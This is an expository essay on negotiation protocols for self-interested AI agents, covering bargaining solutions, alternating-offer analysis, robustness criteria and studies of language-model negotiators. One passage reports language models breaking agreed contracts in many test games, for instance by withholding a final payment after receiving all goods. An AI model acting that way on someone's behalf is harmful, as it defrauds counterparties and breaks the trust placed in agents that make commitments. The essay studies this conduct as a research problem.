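# Negotiation protocols for self-interested AI agents: how they work and when they produce lasting cooperation

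## What a negotiation protocol is and what it has to achieve

Negotiation is the process by which agents with different interests try to reach an agreement that each of them will accept. A negotiation protocol is the set of rules that determines who may make an offer and when, what an offer may contain, when the agents have a deal, and what happens if they never reach one. The theory goes back to 1950, when the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a bargaining situation as one where two individuals can work together for mutual benefit in more than one way. Computer scientists later studied negotiation between programs that different organisations build to pursue different goals. Companies have since begun to hand negotiations to language-model agents, which are large language models that act on instructions over several steps. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang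 and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses such agents to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### Why self-interested agents negotiate

A self-interested agent acts to raise its own utility, a number that expresses how much it wants each outcome. The agent need not be selfish in the everyday sense, because its utility can include how well others do. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, imagines a procurement manager who cares about her supplier's profit because she wants the supplier to stay in business. But a self-interested agent won't give something up unless it gets something it values in return. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that act on someone's behalf. Such an agent has to put that person's interests first, so it should cooperate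 only where both sides benefit.

Suppose a seller can supply a good at a cost of 40, and a buyer values it at 100. A sale creates a gain of 60, and the price determines how they divide it. At a price of 70, each gets 30. At 95, the seller gets 55 and the buyer gets 5. This fits Nash's description, because both can benefit from a sale but there is more than one way to divide the benefit, which gives them a reason to haggle. If the seller holds out for 90 and the buyer refuses to go above 60, each hoping the other will give way first, there is no sale and neither gains anything. So even an agent that cares only about its own share has to consider the other side's. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) makes this point about automated negotiators in general, noting that a proposal has to be worth enough to the other agents for them to accept it.

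Four terms describe the possible outcomes.

- An agent's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no agreement. In the price example this is 0 for both, since the seller spends nothing and the buyer keeps its money.
- An agent's gain is its payoff from an agreement minus its disagreement payoff. The subtraction starts to matter once an agent has an alternative. If the buyer could get the same good elsewhere for 90, its disagreement payoff would be 10, a price of 70 would bring it a gain of 20 rather than 30, and the two agents would have only 50 to share.
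- An agreement is individually rational if it gives every agent at least its disagreement payoff. Every price from 40 to 100 does. A price of 30 doesn't, because the seller would lose 10.
- An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Every price from 40 to 100 passes this test as well, because a change of price helps one agent only at the other's expense. Parting without a deal fails it.

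Note how little Pareto-efficiency demands. It condemns the failed sale, but it is silent between a price of 41 and a price of 99.

Bargaining theory usually leaves out the good and the money and keeps only the utilities. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) gives the standard form, which is a set of points in the plane plus a point for the status quo. Each point in the set shows the two players' utilities from one feasible agreement. In the price example, the efficient agreements lie on the straight line from (60, 0) to (0, 60), and the status quo is (0, 0).

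### Protocol and strategy

A strategy is an agent's own plan for acting within the protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving pieces in chess, and the strategy to how a player chooses the next move. Mohammad writes that the protocol defines "who can do what when". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally separate the two in *TERMS-Bench*, a test of language-model negotiators. Their protocol fixes the order of moves, the actions open to each agent, the rules for revealing information and the conditions for ending the talks. The agent's policy then picks an action based on what the agent knows at that moment.

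The separation between rules and strategies matters because different people control them. Whoever sets up a marketplace can write its rules, but strangers will bring the agents. The designer can only choose rules that lead to good outcomes when those strangers pick their own strategies.

In one of the simplest possible protocols for the price example, the seller names one whole-number price, the buyer says yes or no, and the talks end. The seller's strategy is a price, and the buyer's strategy is a list of the prices it would accept. To predict what will happen, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Suppose the buyer plans to accept 50 or less and refuse anything higher, and the seller asks 50. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because the seller would lose the sale at a higher price and earn less at a lower one,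 and the buyer can't do better than to accept an offer of 50.

But the equilibrium rests on an empty threat. If the seller did ask 60, the buyer would gain 40 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it would do better to accept. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it must remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the agents never expect to reach. Under this stricter test, the buyer accepts any price below 100, and the seller, who foresees this, asks 99 or 100. If the buyer names the price instead, it offers 40 or 41 by the same reasoning. Changing who names the price moves nearly all of the surplus of 60 from the seller to the buyer, even though neither agent's costs or values have changed.

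Software engineers also use the word "protocol" for message standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and pass on tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out that both standards specify how messages are sent but leave open whether the resulting negotiation is efficient or resistant to manipulation. For example, two agents could exchange messages correctly through A2A and still have no rule to help them divide the 60.

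### Agreeing and complying

In the price example, the danger is that the agents fail to agree. The prisoner's dilemma shows a different danger. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. Without an agreement each agent can expect 1, so 1 is the disagreement payoff.

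Now suppose the two agents talk first. The obvious agreement is to cooperate, which is individually rational and Pareto-efficient and gives each agent a gain of 1. But unless something holds the agents to it, such as an enforced penalty or the prospect of future dealings, the payoffs are the same as before the talks, and each agent still does better by defecting. An agent that keeps its promise while its partner defects gets 0, which is worse than if the two had never spoken.

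Ordinary trade has the same structure whenever delivery and payment are separate acts. Suppose the seller and buyer agree on a price of 70. If both keep the agreement, each gains 30. If the seller ships and the buyer doesn't pay, the buyer gains 100 and the seller loses 40. If the buyer pays and the seller doesn't ship, the seller gains 70 and the buyer loses 70. Each is better off cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat there is no sale. The earlier version of the price example left this problem out because it ended when the two sides agreed.

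### Criteria for judging a protocol

Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose five criteria for negotiation protocols between machines built by different designers. The first is efficiency, by which they chiefly mean Pareto-efficiency. They treat the sum of all utilities as a secondary measure because no self-interested agent will accept less for itself to raise the total. The two measures differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where the outcome is Pareto-efficient when only one agent defects, but the payoffs then sum to 3, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation. The second criterion is stability, which means that no agent has a reason to depart from the strategy the designers recommend. The third is simplicity, which means low demands on computation and communication. The fourth is distribution, which means that there is no central decision-maker whose failure would stop the whole system. The fifth is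 symmetry, which means that no agent plays a special role.

The one-price protocol is about as simple as a protocol can be, needs no central coordinator, and has a stable equilibrium. It fails on symmetry, since the agent that names the price takes almost all the gain. It is efficient only if the seller knows the buyer's value. A seller that wrongly believes the value to be 120 will ask too much and lose the sale. Zlotkin and Rosenschein expect their criteria to conflict, and they report one such case. When agents keep the value of their goals private, the stricter of the two mechanisms they study is more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one. They give stability particular weight in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with strategies that nobody has seen before.

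Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, give a similar list but add individual rationality and guaranteed success. Individual rationality seems hard to do without, because agents that expect the rules to leave them worse off will stay away. Guaranteed success, the certainty that the talks will eventually end in agreement, is more doubtful as a general aim, because sometimes the right outcome is no sale, as it would be if the seller's cost were 110.

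More recently, Mohammad has turned such criteria into measures that researchers can compute over many negotiations. He scales each measure so that its best possible value is one.

| Measure | What it records | In the price example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Share of negotiations whose outcome is no worse than disagreement for any agent | A price of 30 lowers it; walking away doesn't |
| Completeness | Among negotiations where a deal could benefit everyone, the share that end in agreement | Walking away lowers it |
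| Optimality | Closeness of the outcome to the Pareto-efficient ones | Full marks for any price from 40 to 100 |
| Fairness | Closeness to a bargaining solution, that is, a rule that picks one agreement from the possible ones | Highest at 70, where the usual rules coincide |
| Welfare | Sum of the agents' gains | 60 before scaling, at any price from 40 to 100 |
| Privacy | How little an agent's partners learn about its preferences | Falls if the buyer lets slip that it would pay 100 |

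Mohammad multiplies the first five into a score for the designer, so a protocol with a zero on any of them scores zero overall. He combines privacy with the agent's expected gain in a separate score for the agent. The two scores can diverge. For example, one protocol he favours does well on the designer's measures but makes agents reveal more about what they want.

All six measures cover only what happens up to the moment of agreement. A protocol could therefore score perfectly from the designer's point of view even if every pair of agents in the prisoner's dilemma promised to cooperate and then defected. To account for lasting cooperation, the list needs at least one more measure, for whether agents keep their agreements.

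### Five ways to spoil the result

A protocol is robust if it still produces good outcomes when some agents misreport, stall, threaten, break agreements or behave unlike the designer's model of them.

A rule that asks both agents for their limits and sets the price halfway between them can reward misreporting. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer values the good at 100, honest reports give a price of 70. If the buyer claims to value the good at only 60, the price falls to 50 and the buyer's gain rises from 30 to 50. But if the seller also misreports and claims a cost of 80, the two reports no longer overlap, and the agents lose a sale that both wanted.

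Stalling helps an agent when the other side is in more of a hurry. Mohammad argues that under the common protocol in which agents take turns making offers, an agent that wastes time will probably get more concessions, and he cites evaluations in which more than 75% of offers were repeats. The losses from delay can be large. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language-model agents, which took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the game-theoretic benchmark. When waiting carried a penalty, the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible joint gain. I would not attribute all of that delay to stalling tactics, because the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and found better contracts.

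A threat works when the other side believes it. If a seller announces "95 or nothing" and the buyer believes it, the buyer must choose between a gain of 5 and a gain of nothing. If the buyer has also vowed never to pay more than 45, and both keep their word, there is no sale. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations that involve threats.

The prisoner's dilemma isolates a fourth failure, breaking an agreement. Unlike the previous three, it causes harm after the talks have apparently succeeded.

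Lastly, agents may depart from the model without intending to exploit anyone. Game theory often assumes that agents know their own preferences exactly and can compute the best strategy effortlessly. Jennings and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Against the second, they cite chess, which has a solution that is too complex to find. Language models deviate from the theory in their own ways. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidding honestly is the best strategy. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other came close but was exact in only 3.3% of them. The experiment was small, and a near miss may lose the bidder little. The errors in Liang and Xu's negotiations were more serious. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

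### Measuring the level of cooperation

Useful measures of a negotiation protocol are the share of the possible joint gain that the agents achieve, how often they reach agreement, and how often they comply with what they agreed.

For the first, the possible joint gain is 60 in the price example and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma (1 for each agent). A share of this gain is a safer measure than average utility. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) observes that an agent whose utility function is ten times another's will make the same decisions and appear to perform far better. Subtracting the disagreement payoffs also helps. Albayaydh and Zhao don't subtract them in their efficiency ratio, which divides the total value achieved by the highest total possible. On that measure, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, but as a share of the joint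 gain it scores zero, because the agents have gained nothing from their talks.

The rate of agreement is the easiest number to collect and probably the least informative. Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain, but these results look less impressive once the cost of delay is included. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the gain a single agent secures for itself, which they break down into the rate of agreement times the agent's share when there is agreement. An agent that reaches agreement in 90% of its negotiations and takes 40% of the gain in each gets 36% overall, as does an agent that agrees in 60% and takes 60%. They count cases in which no worthwhile deal exists separately, because agreeing in those cases is a mistake.

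The rate of compliance reveals broken agreements that the other two measures miss. If the buyer in the sale at 70 takes the good and never pays, the buyer gains 100 and the seller loses 40, so the total gain is still 60. The agents have reached agreement and achieved the whole possible joint gain, even though the buyer has robbed the seller.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) measured agreement and compliance in separate tests, with three recent language models playing the customer and the supplier under a catering contract. In the first test, 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement. In the second, the models had to carry out ready-made contracts over eleven weeks with a program that complied for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Compliance can look much higher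 when counted by turn than by game. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did what the contract required on 83% of its turns before any breach by the supplier, but it broke the contract in 90% of its games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Some breaches are bad luck, because ingredients spoil and deliveries go missing. Even the rule-following program fell short in 2.8% of games as the supplier.

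## Which agreement the protocol should select

In the price example, any price from 40 to 100 is efficient and individually rational. The protocol can include a bargaining solution that selects one, or it can leave the agents to fight over the choice. An even split of the 60 seems natural here because both agents measure their gains in the same money. Choosing is harder when the agents' positions are less alike, because rules that all sound fair then select different agreements.

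### Four rules and four answers

Suppose two agents can share ten hours on a computer that stands idle unless they agree. Agent 1 gains 1 per hour. Agent 2 gains 0.5 per hour and has no use for more than eight hours. If *a* is agent 1's gain and *b* is agent 2's, agent 1 uses *a* hours and agent 2 uses 2*b* hours. The feasible gains are therefore those where *a* + 2*b* is at most 10 and *b* is at most 4. Without an agreement, both agents gain 0.

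| Solution | Rule | Gains (a, b) | Hours for agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product, a × b | (5, 2.5) | 5 and 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Highest gains with a/A = b/B, where A and B are the agents' best possible gains | (5.56, 2.22) | 5.56 and 4.44 |
| Egalitarian | Highest gains with a = b | (3.33, 3.33) | 3.33 and 6.67 |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum, a + b | (10, 0) | 10 and 0 |

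If the agents use all ten hours, a = 10 − 2b. The Nash product is then b(10 − 2b), which is largest at b = 2.5 and a = 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible gains, which are 10 and 4, so a = 2.5b and each agent gets about 56% of its best. Under equal gains, each agent gets 10/3. The utilitarian rule gives agent 1 all ten hours because each hour is worth twice as much to it as to agent 2. Agent 2 has no reason to sign that agreement, since it gets 0 either way.

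### The axioms behind the rules

Theorists defend these rules with axioms, which are conditions that a rule should meet in every bargaining problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the main ones. Nash proposed four:

- Pareto-efficiency.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the agents swap places, they get equal gains.
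- Scale invariance: multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agents lose some options but not the one the rule chose, the choice stands.

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four, and the computer example shows why. Scale invariance lets us measure agent 1's gain in units of 5 and agent 2's in units of 2.5, which turns the limit a + 2b = 10 into x + y = 2. Without agent 2's eight-hour cap, the problem is now symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency together require (1, 1), which is (5, 2.5) in the old units. Restoring the cap removes only agreements that the rule didn't choose, so the answer stays the same.

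The last step is the controversial one. Without the cap, agent 2's best possible gain would be 5 instead of 4, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would also give (5, 2.5). With the cap, the rule gives agent 2 only 2.22, because each agent's share depends on its best possible gain, even if nobody expects to use the option that provides it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom with individual monotonicity, which says that if new agreements become possible and the other agent's best possible gain stays the same, an agent shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule breaks this condition. Suppose each agent could gain at most 1, and Nash's rule selects a compromise that gives each 2/3. If we add an agreement that gives agent 1 a gain of 1/2 and agent 2 a gain of 1, the product of the gains is 0.5, compared with 0.44 for the compromise. Nash's rule therefore switches to the new agreement, and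 agent 1's gain falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even though agent 2's best possible gain is still 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule stays at 2/3 each.

*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the agreements selected by two rules can be. When each agent's best possible gain is scaled to 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agreements can be up to 0.37 apart, and the utilitarian agreement can be up to 0.71 from either.

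The egalitarian rule meets a stronger condition, that no agent loses when the set of possible agreements grows, but it can waste resources. If agent 2 could use only four hours, its gain could not exceed 2, so strict equality would also limit agent 1's gain to 2 and leave four hours idle. The utilitarian rule is always efficient, but it fails both monotonicity conditions. In other problems it can leave an agent below its disagreement payoff, because it doesn't account for what each agent would get without a deal.

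Only the egalitarian and utilitarian rules need utilities to be comparable between agents. Suppose agent 2's developer doubles all its utilities, so that each hour counts as 1. Agent 2 still wants the same things, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still assign the same hours. But the egalitarian rule now gives each agent five hours, and under the utilitarian rule, giving agent 2 nothing is now as good as giving it eight hours. If the developer triples the utilities instead, the utilitarian rule gives agent 2 its full eight hours. A variant called relative utilitarianism avoids this dependence on scale by first scaling each agent's best gain to 1. It also gives agent 2 eight hours, nearly the reverse of the plain utilitarian result with the original utilities.

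Comparing utilities is reasonable if both agents measure utility in dollars for their owners, but much harder to justify if their developers chose their utility scales separately. The other two rules, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, favor the agent that is more willing to take risks. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1 that the country wants high. They settle on 0.5 if neither minds risk. If the country becomes risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash and 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

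### When agents disagree about what is fair

Suppose agent 1 holds out for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 5.56 hours and agent 2 holds out for its egalitarian share of 6.67 hours. Together they demand 12.2 hours, but only ten are available, so they reach no deal and both get nothing. Either rule would have produced a deal if both agents had followed it.

An agent might refuse 3.33 even when the alternative is 0. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges explains that an agent may commit itself to refusing unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. He expects separately developed systems to be especially prone to such clashes, because each learns to cooperate with the partners it met in training. As a human parallel, he cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Western students'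 average offers were usually 42% to 48% of the sum, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. There is some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less well with each other, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues produced this kind of failure in learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They had in mind two companies that train their systems separately and then let them interact. In their simplest bargaining game, two players repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, both get 0. The utilitarian rule favours B and the egalitarian rule favours S. Nash's rule favours tossing a coin that both players can see to choose between B and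 S, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

In the other bargaining game, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Some coins pay out only if both agents step on them together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect coins of its own colour by itself. The utilitarian plan is always to go for the joint coin. A plan that also penalizes inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged agent take a coin for itself. Stastny and colleagues compared the bargaining games with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an older coin game, both of which have one obvious way to cooperate.

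The experiments used two learning methods. With LOLA, an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. amTFT, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative plan that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare, plus a punishment for partners that seem to defect. Each pair scored 0 if cooperation failed and 1 if the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the welfare measures in use.

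In the prisoner's dilemma and the older coin game, agents that had trained separately typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare measure and generally much worse when they didn't. In the bargaining coin game, a pair of utilitarian amTFT agents scored 0.82, but a utilitarian agent with an inequality-averse partner scored 0.12. This was partly because amTFT treated play based on a different welfare measure as cheating and punished it.

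This effect was much weaker among the LOLA agents in that game. Nearly all of them learned something close to the egalitarian plan, so those the experimenters labelled utilitarian differed little from the rest. The study also gave every agent full knowledge of its partner's rewards. Real negotiators would often lack that knowledge, which would probably make it even harder to tell a fairness dispute from a defection.

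### Accepting more than one fairness rule

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving the agent a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. The agent starts with one measure from the set. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent draws again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that a different measure can't explain. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common. In the bargaining coin game, the utilitarian agent's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when its partner accepted both measures, even though the utilitarian agent still accepted only one.

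But partners can exploit a flexible agent. If agent 1 in the computer example accepts both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule, and agent 2 accepts only the egalitarian one, they will settle on 3.33 each, so agent 2 gains by being rigid. If agent 1 expects this and becomes rigid as well, they are back to demanding 12.2 hours.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond their algorithm. If two welfare rules have conflicting equilibria and each agent plays its part in a different one, each agent can get at most the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. In the B-or-S game, that is 2 for one agent and 1 for the other. An agent that tries to be more robust than this must depart from equilibrium play, which leaves it open to exploitation.

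An older proposal gives up some efficiency to protect against exploitation. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests accepting less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think fair for it. Suppose agent 1 thinks (5.56, 2.22) is fair and agent 2 thinks (3.33, 3.33) is. Both could accept (3.2, 2.1), because each gets less than the other thinks fair for it. They waste 2.6 of the ten hours, but neither has let the other gain by exaggerating what fairness requires. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

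A reply to Yudkowsky's post proposes that each agent get what the other thinks it deserves, which here gives payoffs of (3.33, 2.22). Both agents do better than at (3.2, 2.1), and neither can raise its own payoff by changing its stated idea of fairness. The objection is that an agent also loses nothing by cutting the other's share, so the scheme fails with partners that are even slightly spiteful. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent that tries to take more than the other thinks fair loses a little by doing so.

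### Fixing the rule or leaving it to the agents

The main argument for writing one solution into the protocol is that agents lose far more by failing to agree than by using an imperfect rule. In the computer example, switching between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions moves about half an hour from one agent to the other, while failing to agree wastes all ten hours.

Some recent work on automated negotiation also favours building the rule into the system. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) argues that models trained on records of past negotiations reproduce the power imbalances in those records, and it steers a generative model towards the Nash solution instead. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) goes further and concludes that training alone can't reliably produce fair outcomes, so the system has to enforce them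 while it runs. The evidence it cites is more mixed. Training agents to maximise reward destroyed the even balance between them in one experiment, but a better-designed course of training restored most of it in another.

Each agent will prefer the fixed rule that favours it, though. Torges points out that choosing a rule is therefore another bargaining problem, and so is choosing how to choose it. He thinks developers should agree on a rule before they deploy their systems, when they know less about who will benefit and have less reason to fight. This seems right for a new marketplace, but less so once a company can see which rule would have paid it more last year.

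Applying a rule also requires information about the agents' gains, which agents may lie about. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a mediator that uses the direction in which each agent would like to move the agreement, without access to the agents' utilities.

Leaving the choice to the agents would be safer if they tended to have the same rule in mind. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that agents that can't communicate should look for a simple solution with plausible axioms, preferably one that economists already know, because others are more likely to think of it too. There is some evidence of shared inclinations. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), both people and capable language models mostly favored the Nash product over the utilitarian sum where the two disagreed. That comparison gives little evidence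 on Nash against Kalai-Smorodinsky, and Steinerberger cites experiments in which people leaned towards the latter. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open-weight models could divide items without talking and achieve high payoffs for both sides.

*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games for language models, found that no model was both the most efficient and the fairest against all others, and that results depended heavily on which models played each other. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language-model driving agents reached agreement in only 750 of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when their instructions stressed fairness than when both were told to be aggressive. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to make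 concessions to get their proposals accepted, while people held to fairness. It warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation.

Even if the agents choose the rule themselves, the procedure they use favours some rules over others. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, analysed a game in which each agent names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions conflict, the game removes every agreement that gives an agent more than it just claimed, then applies both solutions again to what remains. Suppose agent 1 names Kalai-Smorodinsky and agent 2 names Nash. Agent 1's claim falls from 5.56 to 5.26, then to 5.13, and approaches 5. Agent 2's claim stays at 2.5, because removing other agreements doesn't change the Nash solution. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name Nash. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining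 implementation of the Nash solution*, obtained the same result with all bargaining solutions allowed and any number of players.

Different procedures favour different solutions. Rubinstein's result that alternating offers approach the Nash solution as the agents become more patient also supports Nash. But *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a procedure whose outcome is Nash if the agents can't revise their claims and Kalai-Smorodinsky if they can revise them freely. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) asks which norm a society could most easily sustain if agents can break it at a cost. Depending on the assumptions, the answer is Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or an equal split of the money. The rules for making offers may therefore determine which agreement the agents reach, even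 if the designer hasn't chosen one.

For two agents from separate developers, it is better on balance to fix the rule openly, as long as the protocol can find out their gains well enough to apply it. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky are the better candidates because they don't require a common scale of utility. If the developers can't agree on either, the protocol could still fix a fallback, such as giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. In the computer example, the agents would start from (3.33, 2.22) and have 2.2 hours left to argue over instead of ten. One danger, raised in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, is that an agent could adopt a harsher idea of fairness to worsen the other's fallback, then offer to soften it in return for concessions.

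## Rules for exchanging offers

Under the one-price protocol, the agent that names the price takes nearly all of the 60, because the other agent can only accept or reject it. If the other agent can make a counteroffer, the two split the 60 far more evenly, even though the rules include no bargaining solution.

### Taking turns

In the alternating-offers protocol, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, the agents swap roles and continue until one accepts. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard analysis in 1982. He assumed that the agents know each other's preferences and that both dislike delay, to a degree given by a discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values a gain of 9 now as much as a gain of 10 one round later.

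Suppose both agents in the price example have a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer goes first. Let *p* be the price the buyer offers on its turns and *q* the price the seller asks on its own. The buyer wants *p* to be as low as the seller will accept. Since the seller can refuse and get *q* a round later, the lowest acceptable *p* leaves it indifferent between the two:

*p* − 40 = 0.9 × (*q* − 40)

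The seller, in turn, wants *q* to be as high as the buyer will accept, which leaves the buyer indifferent between paying *q* now and *p* a round later:

100 − *q* = 0.9 × (100 − *p*)

The solution is *p* = 68.42 and *q* = 71.58. The buyer opens with 68.42, and the seller accepts because gaining 28.42 now is worth the same to it as gaining 31.58 in the next round.

The two equations assume that each agent makes the same offer every time, but Rubinstein proved that no other subgame perfect equilibrium exists. To see why, let *M* be the most a proposer can gain in any such equilibrium, and *m* the least. The responder can always refuse and become the proposer, which is worth at least 0.9*m* to it now, so *M* can't exceed 60 − 0.9*m*. The responder will also accept anything above 0.9*M*, so *m* can't fall below 60 − 0.9*M*. Together these limits mean that *M* is at most 31.58 and *m* is at least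 31.58, so the proposer gains exactly 31.58.

The result depends on subgame perfection. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can support any price from 40 to 100, because it allows empty threats like the buyer's in the one-price protocol.

The agents agree immediately because they have nothing to learn from each other and delay reduces the sale's total value to them, from 60 to 54 after one round. The buyer can work out what the seller would get by waiting, offer that much at once, and keep the 6 that the delay would have lost.

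A more patient agent gets a better price because it loses less by refusing an offer and waiting for the next one. If the seller's discount factor drops to 0.8, the first equation becomes *p* − 40 = 0.8 × (*q* − 40), and the price falls from 68.42 to 57.14. The seller's costs haven't changed, and it never waits, but it accepts less because both agents know that it would lose more by waiting.

Faster rounds reduce the advantage of going first. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both agents, the price is 69.85 if the buyer starts and 70.15 if the seller does, and it approaches the Nash solution of 70 as rounds get shorter. Shorter rounds don't remove the effect of unequal patience. If the agents with factors of 0.9 and 0.8 use shorter and shorter rounds but still discount time at the same hourly rate, the price approaches 59.24 whoever starts. Software agents can exchange offers in milliseconds,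 so their owners' patience should affect the price much more than which agent makes the first offer.

The price also depends on whether each round costs a fixed amount or a fraction of the gain. Suppose the cost is fixed, at 1 for the buyer and 2 for the seller. The buyer then opens with 40 and takes the whole gain. If the costs are swapped, the buyer has to offer 99. A designer who charges a fee per message to discourage long talks should therefore be careful, because a small difference in how much the fee matters to each side could decide the whole price.

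People haggle for longer than the theory predicts. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined more than 25 million eBay listings on which buyers and sellers could exchange offers. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, while most ended in a delayed deal or no deal. This is most likely because eBay's traders, unlike those in Rubinstein's model, don't know each other's limits. The traders also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, which seems to reflect a social norm more than a calculation.

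### Deadlines and opting out

In Rubinstein's protocol, agents can exchange offers indefinitely. If there is a deadline, the last offer works as in the one-price protocol, so the agent that makes it can take the whole 60. The other agent has to account for this from the start. The table shows the opening price when the buyer makes the first offer and both discount factors are 0.9.

| Rounds allowed | Last offer by | Price in the first round |
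|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 40 |
| 2 | Seller | 94 |
| 3 | Buyer | 45.40 |
| 20 | Seller | 72.26 |
| 21 | Buyer | 64.97 |
| No limit | Nobody | 68.42 |

With two rounds, for example, the seller can refuse and then take 60, which is worth 54 now, so the buyer has to offer 94. The effect fades slowly, and even with 20 rounds, adding one more moves the price by more than 7. A designer can avoid this dependence on the number of rounds by ending the talks at random. If each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the talks for good, risk-neutral agents behave as if their discount factor were 0.9, and neither can count on making the last offer.

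*Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (Kraus, 2001) adapts alternating offers to software agents in its strategic-negotiation model. The agents act only at times fixed in advance. Each time, one agent proposes an agreement and the others simultaneously accept, reject or opt out. If all accept, they carry out the proposal. If any agent opts out, the talks end in a conflict outcome. Otherwise the next agent makes a new proposal or repeats the one that just failed, since earlier offers are not binding.

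The model has no limit on the number of periods, so the pressure to settle comes from the agents' dislike of delay and the possibility that one of them leaves. No agreement can succeed if any agent would do better by opting out, because that agent would leave.

Under alternating offers, the right to opt out affects the price only when an agent's alternative is better than what it would get by staying. If the buyer can get the good elsewhere for 90, its disagreement payoff is 10 and the Nash solution falls from 70 to 65. Under alternating offers with equal discount factors of 0.9, the price stays at 68.42, because the buyer already gains 31.58 and the seller knows that it won't leave for 10. If another customer would pay the seller 75, the buyer has to offer exactly 75.

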